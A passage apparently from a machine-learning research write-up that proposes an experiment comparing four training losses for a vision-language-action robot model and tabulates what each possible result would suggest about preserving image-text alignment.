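An informative experiment would train four versions of the same VLA on the same robot data. The first would use only the action loss. The second would add the image-text loss, and the third would instead add captioning of the same photographs through the language model. The fourth would add L2-SP, with $\lambda$ chosen so that the encoder's weights move about as far as under the image-text loss. Each would then be evaluated on the zero-shot test described earlier, a robot test in unfamiliar scenes, and VL-Think.

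| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The image-text loss preserves zero-shot accuracy, and the robot does as well as with the action loss alone | The loss of contrastive alignment was a by-product that control didn't require |
| It preserves zero-shot accuracy, but the robot does worse at every useful value of $\mu$ | The match with text competes with features that control needs |
| It preserves zero-shot accuracy, but VL-Think doesn't improve | The VLA doesn't rely on contrastive alignment to interpret instructions |
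| VL-Think improves with the image-text loss, and equally with captions or L2-SP | General preservation of visual information helps, not the match with the old text encoder |
| VL-Think improves only with the image-text loss | Preserving contrastive alignment also helps the language model link words to images |

The captioned photographs might not preserve alignment on the robot's own scenes, since the encoder could still match street photographs to text but lose that ability for kitchen images. One remedy would be to caption the robot recordings. Another would be Nam and colleagues' penalty on changes in an image's scores against random texts, which needs no captions and so could be applied to every robot image in the training data.
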